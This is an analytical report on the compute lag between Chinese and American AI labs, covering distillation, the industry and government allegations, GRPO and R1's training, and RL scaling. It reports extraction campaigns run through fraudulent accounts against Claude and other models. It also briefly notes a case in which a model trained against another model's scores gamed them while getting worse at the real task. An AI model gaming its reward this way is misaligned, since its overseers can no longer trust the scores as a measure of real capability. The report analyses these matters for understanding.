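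If Chinese labs shared every result, they would work like a single large lab. Their compute gap for experiments would then be closer to the sevenfold gap between the countries than to the 16-fold gap between individual labs, and a sevenfold gap produces an expected lag of less than nine months. The real benefit must be much smaller, because Chinese labs don't share everything and American labs can read the same papers and download the same models.

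American developers also learn from Chinese ones. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. Epoch AI notes that ideas and researchers move in both directions, and that companies with a lot of compute can copy the others just as easily. It concludes that copying ideas doesn't favour the followers enough to offset a tenfold compute gap.

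### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers described in 2015, the student model learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 60% and another 30%, the student learns both numbers, which contain more information than the single word the teacher chooses.

Outsiders can't get the full set of probabilities from American companies' models, so Chinese developers use the finished text instead. Strictly speaking, this is training on synthetic data, but nearly everyone calls it distillation. It works roughly like this:

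1. The developer collects prompts, such as programming problems. A typical set has about a million, according to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*.
2. The teacher model answers them, ideally showing its reasoning.
3. The developer throws out wrong or badly written answers.
4. The student trains on the remaining answers by predicting each token from the ones before it, just as in pretraining.

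The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the student must find good answers by itself. Suppose it solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. It will write 10 million tokens, on average, for each correct solution. A teacher that succeeds half the time needs 20,000 tokens, or 500 times fewer. The student can also learn from every token of the teacher's solution, whereas in simple reinforcement learning it learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

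The advantage disappears as the student improves. Once the student also solves half of the problems, using the teacher's solutions saves nothing over generating its own. Distillation is therefore most useful for starting on a new skill. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could begin with solutions from a leading model and then continue with its own training.

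*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes developers using American models not only to write answers but also to invent new tasks, clean up existing training data and grade their own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading is valuable for tasks such as translating a large program into another programming language, where simple checks can miss mistakes.

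### What distillation cannot transfer

Distillation doesn't give the student the teacher's parameters. Toner says it can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't be used to steal a whole model. A Chinese developer still has to pretrain a strong model of its own, and distillation will pass on to that model only the knowledge and skills that appear in the teacher's answers.

The student also can't get the later stages of reinforcement learning from another model, because those stages train it on its own attempts. The developer has to supply the compute to generate these attempts.

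Good answers do not always make good training data. Lambert says that researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs make the student model worse. Developers of leading open datasets have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller teacher often works better. If that is right, Chinese labs may not need the newest American models for much of their training data.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the biggest gains now come from reinforcement learning and that distilled text mostly provides a starting point. He says developers can train without it, as DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1, but less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other developers' models, so he has direct experience of the practice and an interest in defending it.

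### R1 and the Qwen models

The best public experiment on distillation used a Chinese teacher model, DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. Epoch AI estimates that the examples had around 5,000 tokens each, or four billion in total.

Going through four billion tokens once with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations by the six-operations rule. That is roughly one five-thousandth of the compute for R1 itself. These are the results, in per cent:

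| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths problems) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

On MATH, even the smallest student model scores 86% as high as R1. On AIME it scores only 36% as high, so most of the loss does not show up on the easier benchmark. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%, and the smallest student does not do much better.

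The 32-billion-parameter student is closer to R1 in size than the table suggests, because it uses almost as many parameters per token. But R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, which gives it much more room to store facts. This may be one reason the student loses more points on science questions than on mathematics.

DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without R1's examples. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the version distilled from R1. This is strong evidence that good examples can replace a lot of trial and error when the student is much weaker than the teacher. The result is weaker evidence for a model like Kimi K3, whose developer already has strong models and does extensive reinforcement learning.

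### How much compute does it save?

Epoch AI compared the distilled Qwen models with ordinary ones and found that matching the distilled models' scores would take several times as much pretraining for GPQA and hundreds of times as much or more for MATH. A difference that large between two benchmarks suggests that neither is a good guide to general capability.

Epoch AI therefore looked for broader comparisons and found two:

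- Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, where Lambert works, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

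The second comparison is weak because preference votes can hide large differences in ability, as the Arena ratings showed. The mini models do much worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. The two comparisons also measure different savings, one in training data and the other in parameters.

From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. In the lag formula, at the threefold rate of algorithmic progress, a threefold saving shortens the lag by about five months and a sixfold saving by about eight.

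Those savings shorten the lag only to the extent that American developers don't get them too. American labs also train small models on the outputs of larger ones, some of which they never release. OpenAI has said it used synthetic data in pretraining GPT-5, according to Beren, who suspects that other American labs do the same.

Developers also buy examples from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay experts in fields like medicine and mathematics to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren describes this as distilling from humans, and thinks Chinese labs use American models mainly because doing so is much cheaper and less trouble than paying experts. If he is right, distillation saves Chinese developers money more than it gives them something they couldn't get otherwise. CNAS thinks China's lack of a comparable data industry may instead show that its developers depend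 on distillation.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic published the most detailed allegations in February 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. The last column of the table uses Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

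| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agent tasks, coding, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of software tools | 130–325 billion |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical data about the requests, and that other companies in the industry confirmed some of the findings. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

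Anthropic hasn't published the underlying data, and it competes with these companies and supports export controls. But MiniMax's switch would be hard to explain if the accounts belonged to unrelated customers. Some Chinese models have also generated responses in which they are called Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's outputs.

The volumes are large enough to matter for two of the three companies. Lambert puts the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens and compares it with the 20 billion used to fine-tune Olmo 3. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect on its V4 models.

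On Lambert's own assumption, DeepSeek may have collected almost as many tokens as the Qwen experiment used, so the volume alone doesn't prove the effect was negligible. However, many of DeepSeek's requests were for Claude to grade answers, which usually takes fewer tokens than solving a problem, and V4 started from a much stronger position than the Qwen models did.

CNAS overstates the volume when it says a third of the total would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". It cites an estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for that data, so a third of Lambert's total would be eight to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. The companies also didn't take equal shares. MiniMax had nearly 80% of the exchanges, while DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's fine-tuning data.

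### Allegations by OpenAI and the government

OpenAI made similar accusations in a 2026 letter to a congressional committee. According to America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, OpenAI said recent campaigns had gone beyond generating training text to include large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract its models' reasoning, but didn't name those responsible.

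In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said these campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

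Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that month, but Fable 5 had been publicly available only since 9 June. Lambert therefore thinks Fable 5 probably did not influence K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models. Moonshot could still have used older Claude models for K3.

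The most sweeping accusation came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. It named six companies, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists what the agencies accused each of doing:

- DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024.
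- Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025.
- Alibaba had distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models.
- MiniMax had extracted reasoning and data for reinforcement learning.
- StepFun, a smaller start-up, had extracted reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

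The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. They added that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them.

### The Chinese response

China's government rejected the advisory the next day. The Commerce Ministry said the US was using distillation as a pretext to gain an industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to "self-reliance". Moonshot declined to comment, and The Next Web reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

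A Commerce Ministry spokesperson also defended distillation itself, calling it a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The remarks are quoted in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. This is true of the technique, but it doesn't answer the more specific charge that the companies broke the terms of service on a large scale.

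Three American companies have separately reported distillation campaigns, and Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. It is reasonable to accept that large-scale distillation took place, even if some details turn out to be wrong. It is harder to tell how much distillation improved the models.

### Is distillation the core or a supplement?

Several independent experts give distillation a smaller role than the security agencies do, which describe it as the core of these companies' strategy. Chan says distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" the progress of Chinese labs, which have also published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely, and that several other factors matter at least as much. She says public information doesn't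 show how large a role distillation plays.

Lambert is the most skeptical about distillation. He doesn't consider it crucial to the post-training of Chinese models, and doubts that anyone could easily express its effect in months of lag. He expects its importance to keep shrinking, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

These positions are closer than they sound. A company can use distilled data in nearly every model it makes and still get most of its models' capability from pretraining and reinforcement learning. The agencies know more about what the companies did, partly from intelligence they can't publish, but they can't infer from this how good the models would have been without distilled data. Lambert's judgement on that question carries more weight because he has built training datasets of this kind himself.

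Anthropic's claims are more moderate than the agencies'. In its February post, it said that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A later post lists distillation alongside Chinese labs' talent and their use of export-control loopholes.

CNAS argues that the campaigns must be effective, because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't otherwise run them. But distillation is so cheap that even a small benefit would justify it. At $15 per million tokens, the price Moonshot charges for Kimi K3's output, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million. MiniMax alone spent about $140 million on compute for research and development in 2025.

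CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who seemed to confirm that distillation was widespread. These remarks are good evidence that distillation is common, but they don't show how much developers benefit from it.

The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that a lag of a few months, year after year, fits a regular cycle of distillation and release better than it fits independent innovation. However, as the formula shows, a constant compute gap would also produce a constant lag, even if nobody distilled anything.

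The amount of distilled data doesn't seem to determine which Chinese lab has the best models. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot and nearly 90 times as many as DeepSeek, yet Moonshot's models scored highest among Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the first half of 2026. The comparison is imperfect because it covers only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected, and Moonshot may have taken more from other models or chosen its prompts better.

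### Comparing the evidence with IFP's estimate

IFP's estimate, equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute, is within Epoch AI's "several-fold" range, so it is conceivable. But it would require nearly all of the saving to be exclusive to Chinese developers.

Saved chip time can account for little of what Chinese developers gain from distillation. Lambert describes distillation as a way for labs to get more compute without buying chips, and CNAS says it spares Chinese developers' own compute. If Claude used 100 billion parameters per token, a number Anthropic doesn't publish, writing 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² operations, or 0.3% of the estimated training compute for Kimi K3. Even if generating text used chips ten times less efficiently than training does, the share would be only 3%. Nearly all of the benefit must come from the quality of the text, which gives the student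 model good solutions it would otherwise have to find itself.

Measuring the gain from distillation directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders can't work out the gain from test scores either. Chinese models do better on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because they learned coding and science from American models or just because their developers put more work into useful skills.

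If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three to six, and American labs get about half of that benefit (on a log scale) from their own models and human experts, Chinese developers keep an advantage of about 1.7 to 2.4 times, the square roots of three and six. The true figure may be slightly lower because of Lambert's and Beren's arguments about reinforcement learning, or higher if some distillation campaigns went undetected. A range of 1.5 to 2.5 therefore seems a reasonable rough estimate, although the assumption that American labs get half the benefit is a guess.

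At the threefold rate of algorithmic progress, that range equals 1.8 to 4.1 months of lag, or 14% to 31% of the 13-month lead that IFP would expect without distillation. IFP's figure of half could still be right if American labs gain little from their own synthetic data, but the effect could also be much smaller. Interconnected, a technology blog unrelated to Lambert's newsletter, predicts that losing access to American models would be only a temporary setback and would hurt independent start-ups more than large companies with plenty of their own data.

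## How much can post-training and run-time computing make up?

Post-training and run-time compute nearly closed the capability gap once. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 about a month after o1's full release, when nobody had yet used much compute for reinforcement learning. Developers now use a lot of compute for it, and American developers can use more than Chinese ones.

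These methods therefore explain little of today's short lag. Their net effect is probably equivalent to having 0.8 to 1.2 times as much compute, which changes the lag by at most a month in either direction. They do more to make cheap models useful for everyday work than to close the capability gap.

### More from the same pretraining

OpenAI's models of early 2025 show that a bigger pretraining run is no longer the only way to get a better model. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, scored 137.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. o3-mini, a small reasoning model released four weeks earlier, scored 141.0. o1 scored 142.3, and Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, whose versions score between 128 and 130. If that is right, post-training added at least 12 points, or more than ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace.

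DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because V3 and R1 share the same pretraining. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek trained R1, and the supplement to that paper gives these scores:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths, %) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 63.6 | 79.2 |
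| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 1,820 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, %) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs, %) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, %) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 47.0 |

Post-training doubled the maths score but added only five points on obscure facts. The difference is even clearer in o1-mini, which scored 64% in maths and 7% on facts. Reasoning for longer can't produce a fact that the model never stored, so a developer with a small pretraining budget will probably stay behind on knowledge even if it catches up on reasoning.

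### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method it had developed itself. The usual method until then, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This second model is about as large as the one being trained for reasoning, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. Its predictions are also unreliable for long answers, because a reasoning model may correct an early mistake thousands of tokens later.

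GRPO needs no second model, because it compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first experiment, the group had 16.
2. A program scores each answer. In maths it checks the final result, and in programming it runs the code against test cases.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's advantage.
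4. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model writes four answers, only one of them right. The mean score is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, or 0.43.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
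| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 308 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The right answer gets three times the weight of each wrong one. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the procedure doesn't identify which step went wrong. It works because, over millions of answers, useful habits such as checking a result appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

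The fourth step also has to keep the model from changing too much at once. For each answer, the procedure tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

A is the advantage, and ρ is the answer's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If ε is 0.2, the right answer can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, so making it more than 20% more likely in one round gains nothing. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek gave D a weight β of only 0.001 and updated the copy every 400 steps, which let R1-Zero change a great deal over the whole run.

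GRPO saves compute more than it improves results. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did almost as well.

If all the answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the compute is wasted. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce at least one right answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers. R1-Zero started with a success rate of 15.6% on AIME problems, which would give at least one right answer in 93% of groups if all the problems were equally hard. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a fairly good pretrained model to start from.

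Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1 for each right answer when half are right. For its later model V3.2, DeepSeek only subtracted the mean. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this has a drawback too, because rare successes on hard questions then count for less. The choice may not matter much, since *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions and a third, and all three performed about equally well.

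### R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without worked examples. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average human competitor scores about 38%. Its answers grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length near the end of the run, both the model's score and the length of its answers jumped.

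Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the full run produced 5.3 million answers. It took 101,000 H800-hours, or about 70 seconds of one chip's time per answer, including the time spent training on the answers.

R1-Zero was good at maths but unpleasant to use, since it mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base model in four further stages. The table shows how the scores changed, in per cent:

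| Stage | AIME 2024 | Aider (editing code) | AlpacaEval (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 12.2 | 24.7 |
| 1. Fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples | 59.0 | 6.7 | 50.1 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| 3. Fine-tuning on reasoning, writing and software examples | 78.1 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 53.3 | 87.6 |

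R1 scored barely higher than R1-Zero in maths, but more than four times as high in code editing. Much of R1's usefulness came from the later stages of training, where the choice of examples matters as much as the amount of compute.

Training R1-Zero and R1 and producing the fine-tuning data took 147,000 H800-hours, which cost only $294,000 at $2 an hour. That figure excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters.

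Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. For general requests, DeepSeek used another model to score the answers, and in one experiment the scores kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore included such requests only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. It also did little reinforcement learning on software projects because testing each attempt took too long, which is probably why R1 gained only seven points over V3 on software repairs.

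### Longer reasoning at run time

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute on each one. The simplest way is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Doing this with 16 attempts per problem raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, but used 16 times the compute.

Letting the model reason for longer can help much more. *Reasoning Revealed* reports DeepSeek's results for an early version of R1, which solved 21% of AIME problems when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens and 66.7% when it used more than 100,000. That is roughly 23 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

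DeepSeek tried this again in late 2025 with Speciale, a version of V3.2 for which it relaxed the penalty on long answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report on the model, claims that Speciale reached gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and reasons as well as Gemini 3 Pro, which had been released only two weeks earlier. The comparison with Gemini is DeepSeek's own and covers only reasoning.

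A lab with limited chips can use long reasoning on a test but not for millions of users. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each active parameter, so an answer of 100,000 tokens from a model of R1's size takes 7.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. If generating text uses chips a tenth as efficiently as training does, each answer takes about three minutes on an H100. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one attempt at each would take an hour and a half on a single chip. Ten million such answers a day would occupy more than 21,000 chips, about as many as DeepSeek had in 2026, according to the leaked minutes.

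In a benchmark test, a model can use as many tokens as help it, but a developer with few chips may have to ration tokens in its ordinary service. Benchmark scores can therefore make the developer look closer to the leaders than it is in the service customers use.

### Training environments, data and tools

To train a model to act on its own, for example by fixing a bug or searching the web, developers need environments that supply a task, the tools to work on it and a way to check the result. For V3.2, DeepSeek automatically generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks.

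DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' answers. That model performed slightly below the specialists until another round of reinforcement learning closed the gap. The fine-tuning step is distillation from DeepSeek's own models, so it gives the company no access to skills it doesn't already have.

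Training environments could help Chinese developers because building them depends more on engineers than on chips. But American developers build them too, and Chinese and American companies buy some from the same suppliers. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that American companies have a better source of training material in the failures that users around the world encounter in serious work, and that better models then attract more of these users. The argument is plausible, but Gradient Flow gives no data for it.

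The software around a model can also improve its results by giving it a search engine or a calculator, choosing which files it sees and letting it try again after a failed test. R1 could not use such tools, and DeepSeek thought that web access alone might bring R1 close to human experts on science questions. The wording of a prompt can also help, as Z.ai's special maths prompt did for GLM-5.2.

Most of these improvements are easy to copy, so they should help both sides about equally. Gradient Flow nevertheless describes the American lead in coding agents as large, with no sign of shrinking. It gives no measurements, but the longer lags on multi-step tasks support this view.

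### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning?

DeepSeek's post-training budget grew quickly from almost nothing. The last row depends on the assumption that the "pre-training cost" in the V3.2 report means the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

| Model | Released | Post-training (H800-hours) | Share of pretraining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
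| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 147,000 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | more than 266,000 | more than 10% |

DeepSeek's V3.2 report lists insufficient post-training compute as one of three main weaknesses of open models, and says that their gap with closed models "appears to be widening". It also calls V3.2 comparable to GPT-5, although V3.2 scored more than five points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

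American labs increased their reinforcement learning compute faster. Khatri and colleagues cite announcements by OpenAI and xAI that it rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, in about four months, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

The gap could therefore be much wider in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Suppose that half of GPT-5's training compute went into reinforcement learning, roughly the share that the Hindustan Times gives for American companies today. Based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the total, that would be 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 100 times the minimum for V3.2. The gap in pretraining would be only about tenfold. The one-half share is an assumption, but if the share were only a tenth, the gap in reinforcement learning would still be 20-fold.

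V3.2 is also a year old. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and the latest GLM models may have had much larger post-training budgets, so the gap for current models could be narrower.

The gap in computing for research is also large. Khatri and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare training methods, without producing a leading model. That is nearly three times the total DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero and R1, and the chips were much faster than DeepSeek's.

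### Why a new method narrows the gap at first

The first few doublings of compute for a new method are cheap because nobody has spent much on it yet. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to post-train V3 and 147,000 for R1, an increase of almost five doublings, for under $300,000. Another five doublings would take 4.7 million chip-hours and cost $9.4 million, and five more after that would cost about $300 million. A company with a sixteenth of OpenAI's compute can easily afford the first of these increases but not the last.

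The blog post *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* also calls early 2025 the perfect moment for a fast follower, because American companies had not yet scaled up their reasoning models.

Rapid growth in compute also shortens the lag when the follower can't match the leader's spending. If compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold every four months and algorithms improve threefold a year, the lag formula gives about four months for a 16-fold gap, instead of 12. The shorter lag applies only to skills that depend mainly on reinforcement learning, and only if the follower's budget grows as fast as the leader's.

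Reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing this way. A company that raises reinforcement learning from a twentieth of its compute to a half has increased it tenfold without buying more chips. After that, the share can at most double, and further growth has to come from more chips. The lag then moves back towards what the overall compute gap would produce.

DeepSeek's history fits this pattern. R1 was one to four months behind, depending on which OpenAI model it is compared with, and V3.2 was more than seven months behind at the end of the same year. But Kimi K3 cut the lag to four to six months in July 2026, so fading gains from reinforcement learning can't be the full explanation.

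### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues measured how a model's success rate changes as reinforcement learning uses more compute. They found an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling and C is the compute used. C_mid is the compute that brings half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the largest experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well.

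The next table applies the formula to invented numbers. Success starts at 20% and can reach 80%, C_mid is 100, B is 1 and the leader always has 16 times as much compute as the follower.

| Follower's compute | Follower's success | Leader's success | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 25.5% | 56.9% | 31.5 |
| 100 | 50.0% | 76.5% | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 74.5% | 79.6% | 5.1 |

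On a given kind of task, the difference between leader and follower is small at first because neither has improved much. It is largest in the middle, when the leader has improved much more than the follower, and shrinks again as both approach the ceiling. A follower can therefore almost catch up on one kind of task, such as school competition maths, while the leader has moved on to harder ones.

Current models may be far from the ceiling on many tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that gains usually flatten very late, beyond the reach of most training runs with limited compute. Until then, each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points, much as in pretraining. The paper's forecasts held up well in maths when compute was doubled, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

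Reinforcement learning is also more efficient when it starts from a better pretrained model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, highlights a result from Khatri and colleagues in which a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer with more compute for pretraining therefore also gets more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. Post-training can't fully replace pretraining if its efficiency depends on the quality of the pretrained model.

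### Do Chinese developers have better methods?

Better methods could still give Chinese developers an advantage, since some training recipes have a higher ceiling than others. MiniMax, for example, found that the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer reduces the mismatch. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, this change raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

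In mixture-of-experts models, the two programs may also send the same token to different experts. DeepSeek records which experts the model used while generating text and makes the training software use the same ones, which the company calls crucial for stable training.

But these methods are public. Khatri and colleagues used MiniMax's precision fix and token-weighting rule in their own recipe, which did better than the Chinese recipes they tested, including versions of DeepSeek's and MiniMax's.

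Since distillation can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, this is where a shortage of chips hurts most.

Chinese developers' advantages and disadvantages probably nearly cancel out. They have good methods and attention that uses little compute on long texts, but they have less compute for reinforcement learning and usually smaller base models. The range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the net effect is a judgement based on these factors, because no one has measured it. The range excludes the general gains from post-training to avoid counting them twice.

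### Cost per useful task

Cheap models can be the better choice even if they are less capable. bdtechtalks, in *The magic sauce that makes DeepSeek-V3.2 so damn efficient*, gives the cost of putting several models through Artificial Analysis's tests in late 2025:

| Model | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | $380 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $380 |
| GPT-5.1 (high setting) | $859 |
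| Gemini 3 Pro | $1,201 |

These figures reflect both token price and the number of tokens each model used, so they are more informative than price lists. V3.2 cost a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.1. Even if it had solved only half as many tasks, each solved task would have cost an eighth as much.

However, a low price doesn't prove that a model needs little compute, because the developer may accept a small profit or a loss. Not all Chinese models are this cheap, either. Kimi K2 Thinking cost seven times as much as V3.2, and Moonshot has since charged much higher prices for Kimi K3.

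Test costs also leave out what happens when a model fails. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which sells software for measuring companies' use of AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle around 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. He said American models still do better on the most complex tasks. The figure comes from Larridin's own customers, and Kanitkar didn't say what counts as "reasonably well" or how many of the same tasks American models handle.

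Suppose a Chinese model costs $1 per task and succeeds 75% of the time, while an American one costs $5 and succeeds 95% of the time. If an engineer paid $90 an hour needs ten minutes to fix a failure, the Chinese model costs an average of $4.75 per task and the American one $5.75. If a fix takes an hour, the averages are $23.50 and $9.50. The Chinese model is the better choice only when a failure costs less than $20 to fix and somebody notices it.

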